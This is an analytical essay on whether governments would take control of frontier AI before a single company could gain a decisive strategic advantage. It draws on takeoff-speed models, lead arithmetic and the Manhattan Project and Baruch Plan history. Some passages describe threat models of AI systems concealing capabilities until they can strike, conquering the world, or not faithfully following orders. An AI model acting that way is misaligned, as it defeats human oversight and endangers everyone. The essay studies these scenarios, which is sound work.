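# How Gradual AI Progress Could Move Decisive Power from AI Companies to States

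## The argument that gradual progress brings governments in first

A few private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For more than a decade, writers on the dangers of AI have asked who would hold power if such a system came to outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Some expected a single company to hold it, because its system would improve so fast, and so far out of public view, that the company could decide humanity's future before anyone else understood what had happened. Others think governments will step in earlier. They expect AI to improve over years, through products that people see and use, and they think no government will leave a technology with such military value in private hands once its officials understand it.

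Both camps accept that a state is far stronger than a company today. They disagree mainly about how much time the state will have to use that strength.

### How long a takeoff lasts

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to the book, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff months or years, and his fast takeoff minutes to days. He tied the speed to two quantities:

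rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. While humans do the work, optimization power grows about as fast as a company can hire people and buy computers. Once the system does most of the work on its own successor, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence, and growth becomes exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises, because the easy improvements were made first, progress can stay slow. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would leave people no chance to respond unless they had prepared beforehand. Productivity Readers (2020), in a summary of *Superintelligence*, quote his warning: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

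In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At 3% annual growth, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of roughly 19% a year, which the world economy has never reached, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes several years of extraordinary change before the explosive phase begins. He expected this because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact as the real thing. He thought this pattern had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. That exception complicates the argument that gradual progress brings governments in first, because the atomic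 bomb is also the best-known case of a state taking charge of a new technology. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten.

"Slow" therefore covers anything from a few years to centuries, depending on the writer. The useful distinction for who gets control is between a gradual takeoff, which lasts years and produces visible and useful intermediate systems, and a fast takeoff, which lasts days to months with little outward warning. Smooth progress can still be quick. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes, AI goes from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. A legislature could spend most of that period on a single bill, even though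 the model has no sudden jumps.

### One drastic act, or a process with many hands

The clearest statement of the idea that a company might act alone is *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s. He used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. He argued that caution by the leading developer cannot be enough, because about two years after the leader can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He concluded that while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act, a single drastic action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. His example was burning all GPUs, the processors on which companies train AI. He said he did not advocate this and chose it to show roughly how much power the act would need. He also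 argued that no action weak enough to be safe would work.

The term is older than the essay. According to an editor's update in the forum thread *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, the reference site Arbital once defined "pivotal" to include events that destroy the world as well as events that save it. The editor narrowed the definition to events that save the world, which is how most writers use the term.

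A company that could carry out such an act would have, at least briefly, something close to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition: an actor has this advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz doubts that AI would soon allow even a superpower to meet this demanding standard.

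Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, proposed the pivotal process in 2022 as an alternative. Many actors would gradually achieve the same protection through laws, agreements and shared safeguards. Critch imagined an internet with far better security and devices that shut down any infrastructure running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed part of it, and a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it. He thought the process safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and because a laboratory that plans to force a result on everyone frightens its rivals into racing it. He admitted that the coordination problems are very hard. A process also needs some way to deal with a country that refuses to take part, and companies have none.

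### The argument step by step

Seth Herd's short 2024 post *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* contains the argument that governments will take control first. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.) Put in order, and starting from Christiano's picture of progress, the argument is as follows.

1. AI improves through a series of systems that are visible and valuable before any of them could give one actor control over everyone else.
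2. Officials notice the military and economic weight of those systems.
3. Those officials hold legal force over the companies, whose staff and data centres sit on the state's territory.
4. The government uses that force before any company has a system strong enough to act over its head.

If all four hold, the decisive choices about AI belong to states by the time anyone could make them.

Researchers seriously disagree about whether the intermediate systems will give a usable warning. In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that there is always some precursor but denied that it must have a proportionate effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). For example, no small attack a year before 11 September 2001 drew a tenth of the headlines. He argued that a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to strike, so a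 small technical step between them could look from outside like a sudden break. He mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until catastrophe arrived.

This objection is strong against the claim that growth statistics will alert governments. It is weaker against Herd's version, which requires only that specialists see what the systems can do. An intelligence agency would learn a good deal from a cyberattack or a weapons design even if gross domestic product stayed on trend. Herd's version fails if a company, or an AI system, keeps its best capabilities hidden until the end.

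Herd expected politicians to miss the implications until it was too late, and put his confidence in the people who work in national security. Yudkowsky's other objection is stronger here. He pointed to the Covid pandemic, in which governments clearly noticed the problem but, in his view, let regulators keep working slowly and failed to build more vaccine factories. Officials can pay attention to a problem for a long time without taking the steps that an anxious observer thinks obvious.

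The argument is strongest on legal force. Herd observed that a government can control AGI without building it, by sending armed officers to the company and demanding a part in every consequential decision. A company that moves abroad only changes which state can do this. In a fuller 2025 version, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, he judged that current American law already appears adequate if officials take AGI seriously as a military technology. Forethought, a research institute, similarly argues in *AGI and World Government* that a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government project or an international consortium, because the company's own government starts with far greater hard power, can monitor it, and can step in once the danger is clear. A project run by the government itself does not face the same constraints.

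One commenter on Herd's post objected that technology firms can influence elections and own the channels officials would use to plan a takeover. Herd replied that this might be true of Google and Meta, but that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control media. Herd also argued that existing security law means the government would not need secret new legislation.

In a comment on Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an essay that predicts growing state control over AI companies by means short of ownership, Herd suggested why so many people had pictured the endgame as a contest among companies. He blamed "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", which he thought was reasonable for people who expected a fast takeoff but out of date with even a few years of slow progress. The comment links to his earlier post and, apart from this explanation, makes no new argument. More recently, testdrivenzen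 complained in *AI researchers don't understand the state* that people who work on AI still treat governments as background, although a company that performs a pivotal act would have to override every government on Earth.

The diagnosis fits some of the early literature but is unfair to Bostrom. In 2014 he asked whether authorities would see an intelligence explosion coming, and called the question important. Carrigan's *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023) quotes a passage in which Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard. Bostrom expected them to start monitoring researchers once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be close. Carrigan found even this too hopeful. The diagnosis also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's Covid example, in which humanity pays attention but still responds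 slowly.

### Warning time and response time

The four steps come down to one condition. Warning time is the time between the first public sign of a dangerous capability and the moment one actor could use it decisively. Response time is the time a government needs to notice, decide and take effective control. States get there first if

warning time > response time.

Suppose a company releases a system that can find serious flaws in military software, and that 30 months later its successors could overpower any opponent. Suppose also that the government needs 4 months to grasp what the system means, 8 months to settle which agency is in charge and on what legal basis, and 6 months to put inspectors and security staff in place. The government would then have control after 18 months, a year before those successors arrive.

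Now suppose the company uses the system for its own research, which cuts the 30 months to 10. The government, as competent as before, understands the danger by the fourth month, but in the tenth its departments are still arguing over who should act. The company gains decisive power 8 months before the government would have.

Legal preparation and company secrecy matter for policy because either could change who wins in this example. If the government had settled its legal powers in advance, so that deciding took 1 month and securing the company took 3, its response time would fall to 8 months and it would win even the short race. But if the company in the slower case kept its system private for the first 15 of the 30 months, the government would have only 15 months of public warning and would lose despite the gradual takeoff. A government that fully understood the situation but chose not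 to act would lose however much warning it had.

Published guesses put the time governments need close to the time they would have. In the discussion under Cheng and Katzke's essay, one of the two expected government involvement to scale up over two to five years. Davidson's model allows about four years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that is significantly superhuman. If governments start at the 20% mark, they would finish between two years before and one year after AI becomes significantly superhuman. Both figures are estimates from before the systems of 2026. The comparison is also rough because governments can gain some kinds of control before others. Herd points out that informal monitoring and steering are fairly easy and can grow as AGI seems nearer. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions will come due far faster than human institutions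 are designed to handle. On these estimates, I would not count on a takeoff of three or four years being gradual enough for governments to come first.

### What a state gets when it steps in

"Power moves to states" can mean at least three things. A state has a veto when it can stop a company from releasing or running a system. It has command when it decides what the company develops, for whom and under what safeguards. It has ownership when it holds the company or its models as property. Cheng and Katzke stress that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. A government can hold shares and leave the managers alone, or direct a company closely through contracts and orders without owning any of it. They expect the US government to want only certain kinds of control, chiefly over uses that affect national security.

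A veto is enough for a state to stop a company from carrying out a pivotal act, but the state needs command to do something similar itself. Command may also be harder to obtain late than early. *The US government may find it difficult to seize control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that once AI systems do most of a laboratory's research, officials could shut the laboratory down but would struggle to check that the systems were faithfully following their orders.

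The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 article, argues that the United States is already on the path of soft nationalization. Its evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order, which imposed reporting duties on developers of powerful models. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Reporting duties don't give a government a veto, command or ownership, but they let it respond faster because officials learn of a capability sooner. Each of the cases below therefore raises two questions: how long the government took to gain effective control, and which of these three powers it gained.

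## Whether one company could stay far enough ahead to act alone

A company that hoped to act before its government stepped in would also need a long lead over its competitors, because a rival a few weeks behind could copy or counter whatever it did. Such a lead looks unlikely in a gradual takeoff, since many firms work on similar systems and no single firm makes more discoveries than the rest of the world combined.

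*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that one project could pull away even if AI progress is gradual. He put the chance at 30% or more that a single AI project, or a single AI system, would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. He worried that an AI system inside the leading project might conquer the world, though he did not expect a human group to do so. He also thought a careful project might use its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

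### How a short lead could become a large one

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He then asked how far ahead a great power would have had to be, during and after the real Industrial Revolution, to defeat everyone else. His answer was about 30 years. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. He also used chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point gap gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

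If progress runs ten times faster, the same advantage takes 3 years to build up, and at a hundred times faster it takes 0.3 years, or under four months. The reasoning fits in one line:

technological lead = calendar lead × speed of progress relative to today

A company's calendar lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Its technological lead is the same gap measured in years of progress at today's pace. At that pace, a company four months ahead has a technological lead of four months. At ten times that pace, the same four months contain 40 months of progress. Kokotajlo thought a technological lead of 30 years sufficient, though his baseline was the pace of the Industrial Revolution. For a four-month calendar lead to contain 30 years of progress, progress would have to run at 90 times the baseline pace, whichever baseline is used.

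The 30-year figure is shaky. One commenter replied that Germany's 1939 army would have run out of fuel in 1910, because industry then could not have supplied it. The commenter also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The United States had an overwhelming advantage there and still suffered a political defeat.

Another commenter objected that the 30-year rule came from great powers, which already made up a large part of the world economy. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of that economy and would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and population and ruled it three years later. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats income as a measure of power, but it doesn't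 support the 30-year rule, which he had derived from industrial states with armies.

### Whether it pays to keep secrets

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how the leader could build such a lead. Each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them or keep them private. It can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries therefore has the most to work with, makes new discoveries slightly faster, and moves further ahead of the second-best project. It doesn't need to out-invent the rest of the world, because it can also use everything the world publishes.

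To stay far enough ahead to act alone, a company would have to protect its secrets and keep raising money. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would increase only a little, since people would still run the institutions involved. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but the laws failed. He thought this was because a whole economy leaks much more than one project. He also noted that AI companies already went years without a profit, and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing something like a billion dollars a year. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leading project for about five years.

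Christiano replied that a project that refuses to sell its technology would have less to invest than competitors that sell theirs, because companies use the revenue to finance more research. In a fast-growing economy, the gap widens every year. Kokotajlo conceded that backers rich enough to fund the leading project in one year might be far poorer a few years later than those who had invested in firms that sold their products.

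Another commenter suggested that a company could get around this by selling the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. But customers and officials can see what the product does, so funding research this way gives the company's government earlier warning. Selling weaker versions while keeping the best system private would preserve both the income and the surprise, at least while the weaker versions stayed competitive.

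Rivals could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo thought they would struggle, because a coalition large enough to hold back the leading project would contain many people willing to leak or sell its research. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength. Christiano expected something closer to the ordinary world economy, with firms paying for each other's technology, and saw no reason a few people would have to control it. Even if Kokotajlo was right, no single company could dictate to the rest.

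Kokotajlo and Christiano both found a decisive lead easier to imagine for a state than for a company. Kokotajlo doubted that a company could take over the world just by selling excellent products, since it would draw too much attention and someone would eventually nationalise, tax or copy it. He proposed a government as a better candidate for his scenario. A state can tax an entire booming AI economy and spend the money on a secret project that never has to sell anything. Its budget grows with the economy, so Christiano's objection about funding no longer applies. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others and "eventually be able to win a war handily".

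### The mistake in the original argument

Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone discovers things ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of months ahead.

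He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its discoveries private, the distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the gap stays at three seconds. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own staff and 90% come from published work, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them then grows a little, while the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

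Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and progress reaches ten times today's speed. In one year the leader gains 120 months' worth of progress, measured at today's pace, with 108 coming from public work and 12 from its own. Its rival gains the same 108 and adds 9 of its own, so the technological lead grows from 4 months to 7. But the rival now covers almost 10 months' worth of progress every month, so it needs only about three weeks to reach the leader's position. To stay four months ahead on the calendar, the leader would need a technological lead of about 40 months. It would have had to make roughly 36 months' worth of discoveries that year that its rival neither made nor copied.

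Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century, unless the leader does a large share of all research itself. One reader asked whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas at all, and Kokotajlo admitted that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. The question makes little difference in the example above, where a technological lead of 7 months is far short of 30 years and a calendar lead of three weeks is far short of the 0.3 years he thought necessary at the very fastest pace.

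He still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He also stressed that he had always pictured a company gaining control of the US government from within, through lobbying and activism that AI made more effective, rather than fighting it. Such a company would need a much smaller lead over its rivals. For a company acting openly and alone, though, the flaw badly damages the argument, which then depends on how much of its progress a leader can keep to itself.

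### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

An economic model from the American research organisation RAND makes that question more precise. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma (2026) defines such an advantage as a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter. His model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware, and also in capital when investment adjusts slowly. He assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably, and he leaves out misuse and loss of control.

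While hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations describe the contest:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The two λ terms measure what each gap does if left alone. A negative value means that it closes through imitation and the spread of knowledge. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than others can copy it. The term β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ how much better AI encourages wider use. A lead becomes self-reinforcing if λx is positive, or if

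β × ρ > λx × λz

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λ values are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of β and ρ (0.81) is greater than the product of the λ values (0.04), so the leader pulls away even though each gap would close by itself. In another example, both λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of β and ρ (0.005) is less than the product of the λ values (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

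When chips, data centres or electricity run short, the leader can use AI only as widely as its hardware allows. The shortage often slows the divergence, but it can also protect the leader if the leader spends its extra income on hardware faster than the follower can. If μ measures how strongly a gap in income widens the gap in hardware, and λh measures how the hardware gap changes by itself, the condition for divergence under rapid investment becomes β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). The leader then needs enough income to keep adding hardware, as well as good ideas.

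Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Investment adjusts fast | Investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
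| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In every row, only 20 to 24% of runs were of the kind in which the gap eventually closes. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed how often the blocs diverged. A three-month lead, shorter than the four months in the example above, led to an extreme outcome in about two runs out of five.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about five of every eight runs. In the model, a positive λx always produces divergence. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Of the rest, 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware and 2 through the feedback between use and learning. He describes the results as patterns within the model, not forecasts.

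To get his upper limit of 0.50, he also assumes that only the leader automates AI research, which makes its software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that half of that progress matters for the quality of its AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation and leaks. This quarter plays the same role as the private share of ideas in Kokotajlo's review. If rivals automate their research at about the same time, or copy the results quickly, λx should be near or below zero, and most of the dramatic runs disappear.

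How quickly these simulated leads grow also matters for governments. When λx was positive, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and the other routes took longer. Sytsma tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response combined tight controls on chips and on the leader's wider expansion. It prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of runs with a negative λx but in only 12% of runs with a positive one. Even when the follower acted early, it succeeded in only about a quarter of the runs with a positive λx. For both signs of λx, acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact number.

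The actors in the model are blocs rather than companies, and each bloc includes its firms, its government and the income of its whole economy. The hardware route in particular depends on that income, which a government can tax and a single firm cannot. Sytsma also leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into military or political power. A lasting lead of this kind would therefore put a bloc ahead of its rivals, but it would not determine whether the company or the state was in charge within the bloc.

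### Measuring the lead between real companies

To apply the lead formula to real companies, an outsider can count the months between the release of the best model and a rival's release of one as good. The same method works for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The time they take to match the best private model is the leader's calendar lead over the public, and if that lead is short, secrecy has given the company little advantage.

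This method misses models that companies have built but not released. Suppose one company releases its best model two months before its rival matches it. If the leader's internal system is five months ahead of its public one, and the rival's is one month ahead, the real lead is six months. At ten times today's speed, that lead would equal 60 months of progress at today's speed, instead of the 20 calculated from release dates. If instead the rival is holding back five months of work and the leader only one, the rival is two months ahead.

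In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies go quiet early in the takeoff, when the front-runner is a year ahead of the second-best project. That lead shrinks to six months midway through. He equated the six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. His stated speeds of 10 to 100 times give 5 to 50 years, so the higher range requires progress to have sped up a further threefold. In either case, outsiders who relied on public releases would lose sight of the lead just as it began to matter, though a government with inspectors inside the companies could still measure it.

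## The Manhattan Project and the failed plan for international control of the atom

People who expect governments to take charge of AI often cite the atomic bomb, and some writers now call for an "AI Manhattan Project". Between 1939 and 1946 the US government went from having no nuclear programme to owning every important part of the field. It then offered to give up its monopoly under an international agreement, but the offer failed. That failure matters as much as the takeover, because a state that takes control of a decisive technology still has to deal with other states.

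### From Einstein's letter to Army control

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a small advisory committee on uranium. Civilian research bodies ran the work from June 1940, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved a much larger effort. The Army took over in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves became head of the Manhattan Project that September. His organisation tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, over 90% of which went to building factories and producing fissionable material.

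In August 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made the government the sole owner of fissionable material in the country. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period for lessons about AI, reports that conservatives had wanted more military oversight and liberals less. The supporters of civilian control won, and a new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants in January 1947.

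The government took 37 months to respond, counting from Einstein's letter to Groves's appointment. The bomb was ready 34 months later, so the government had control almost three years in advance. However, no American firm was trying to build a bomb, so the government was not racing a company. It had to create the industry that it controlled.

The case also gives little support to the idea that gradual progress alerts officials, since the bomb was Christiano's main exception to gradual progress and Roosevelt had no early product to see. A few physicists worked out the danger from theory and went to the president. That supports Herd's view that governments can act on what specialists tell them, without an economic boom to catch their attention.

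### The terms DuPont accepted

The government had no staff who could build factories on this scale, so it hired companies, with DuPont, a chemicals and explosives maker, as its main contractor for plutonium. On 3 October 1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, DuPont agreed to design and build a chemical separation plant, and Groves then asked it to assess the reactors as well. By 31 October he was asking it to take on the whole plutonium effort and telling its managers that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer.

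DuPont's managers hesitated, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Nuclear reactors were far outside their experience, and they were short of technical staff. They thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely even under the most favorable assumptions. But they accepted, and Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December.

The government paid all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders wanted no profit from the Second. The government also took the patents. *General Patents*, a volume of the project's official history, records that after a presidential directive to control the project through patents, officials added an assignment clause to new contracts and began renegotiating old ones. In return, DuPont got protection against losses and liabilities. Roosevelt personally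 initialled a letter in which the government accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards, according to Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, an extract from Groves's memoir. Officials paid DuPont the full dollar soon after Japan surrendered, but the contract had not run its full term, so government auditors objected and the company had to return 33 cents.

DuPont insisted on complete control of the work, and Groves liked this because it spared him from coordinating scientists and industry. The government therefore owned the project and decided its purpose, while a private firm designed the plants and ran them day to day.

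This arrangement left the government dependent on DuPont, because it owned the plants but had no control over the people who knew how to run them. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. The secretary of war pleaded with DuPont's president to stay, but he declined. When officials wanted DuPont back in 1950 to build new reactors, the company demanded full responsibility for them and a letter from President Harry Truman confirming that national security required the work. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the financial terms were the same as at Hanford, including the one-dollar fee.

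### The offer to give up the monopoly

In 1944, well before the bomb was ready, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks. Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. That September, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves expected the American monopoly to last much longer, partly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, just under five years after the warning.

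In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, then led the committee that prepared the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, led its panel of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the ideas in their March 1946 report.

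The panel thought that inspection alone would fail. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with military uses, while countries kept peaceful research and power stations under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to work out what it was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. It would also do its own weapons research, since a body that only policed others might not recognise a new danger. The panel also planned to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, but this is not technically possible.

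Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms. His most famous change was to demand fixed penalties for violations, with no veto over them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but that one which seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months. He argued that this left too little time for debate in the Security Council, where any of the five great powers could block action. With a veto, a single member could delay the response beyond those 12 months of warning.

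Critics including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann replied that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the other members could go to war with or without a vote, and a vote would not make that war any easier.

Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry, and made a survey of uranium supplies one of the Authority's earliest tasks. Though the survey covered the whole world, the Soviet Union would have given up much more by it than the United States. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium reserves and the state of their research, and that the plan required them to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

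Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that reversed the order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority, which also owns all mines | The Authority, with mining left to private firms | National governments, under a ban on weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In the last stage, with no date | Once the control system is fully working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
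| Who punishes violators | Left open | All members, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, with the veto intact |

The American proposal would have required Soviet officials to reveal their mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs and could make more. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building their own.

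The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* concludes that neither side showed any willingness to change its position over the next six months. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, uses Soviet cables to show a small exception. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and a Soviet scientific adviser had recently warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. The change was probably meant more to improve how the Soviet side looked than to win over the Americans.

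The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper article from that day in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no practical effect because the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. After the Soviet test and the start of the arms race, it had more than 10,000 by 1959.

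### Why the plan failed

Some accounts attribute the failure to Stalin. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without "any interference or control from the outside". Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. In 1946, however, Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor, and their first bomb test was about three years away, so the Carnegie Endowment (2005) overstates the Soviet position when it says that Stalin was close to getting a bomb.

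Other accounts blame the American offer. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) reports that Oppenheimer called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Time's *Atomic Age*, written close to the date of the vote, criticised both sides as inflexible and said Baruch's talk of punishment gave the Russians some excuse to complain of blackmail. One historian argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Summerscales notes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's plan at once.

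Baruch's changes to the Acheson–Lilienthal report can explain why the Soviets rejected his plan so quickly, but not the main dispute. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process, which the report would also have allowed.

Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise that neither version of the plan solved the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike in the Soviet Union. They conclude that several causes were each enough to defeat the plan, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. American domestic politics made things worse. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress trusted him, and scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over the Atomic Energy Act. Historians still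 know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones. But the inspection problem seems the strongest of these explanations, because it would have remained under a more flexible American negotiator, and perhaps under a less suspicious Soviet leader.

The United States could also have used force. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. A successful attack would have been close to a pivotal act by a state. But the public was tired of war, and many officials considered an unprovoked attack un-American. Many were also so sure of the American lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The United States therefore neither made a bargain nor attacked during its four-year monopoly.

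### What carries over to AI

In 1942 no company owned the technology for an atomic bomb. DuPont could accept a dollar and hand over its patents because the bomb was a wartime sideline to its large chemical business. An AI company's models are most of its business, and investors have paid for them. A president who wanted DuPont's terms from an AI company today would be taking existing property instead of commissioning something new. The government would also need the company's staff more than Groves needed DuPont's, because in 1942 the key scientific knowledge was in laboratories the government already funded.

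The atomic bomb had no mass market, so no customers lost a service when the government classified the work. People and firms around the world already use AI, so closing it off would anger them and cut the income that pays for research.

Much AI progress is public, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret. A government should therefore get earlier warning about its own companies, but rival governments get the same warning. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that the AI field is easier to enter than nuclear technology was. A state that took over its AI companies should not count on a monopoly as long as the four years the United States had with the atomic bomb.

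Private ownership would also complicate any international bargain. Baruch could offer to put Hanford under international control because his government owned it, whereas an American negotiator at the US–China summits of 2026 would have been offering the property of private companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on international law, notes that bodies like the UN are often ill-suited to the direct participation of private firms, and often strongly opposed to it.

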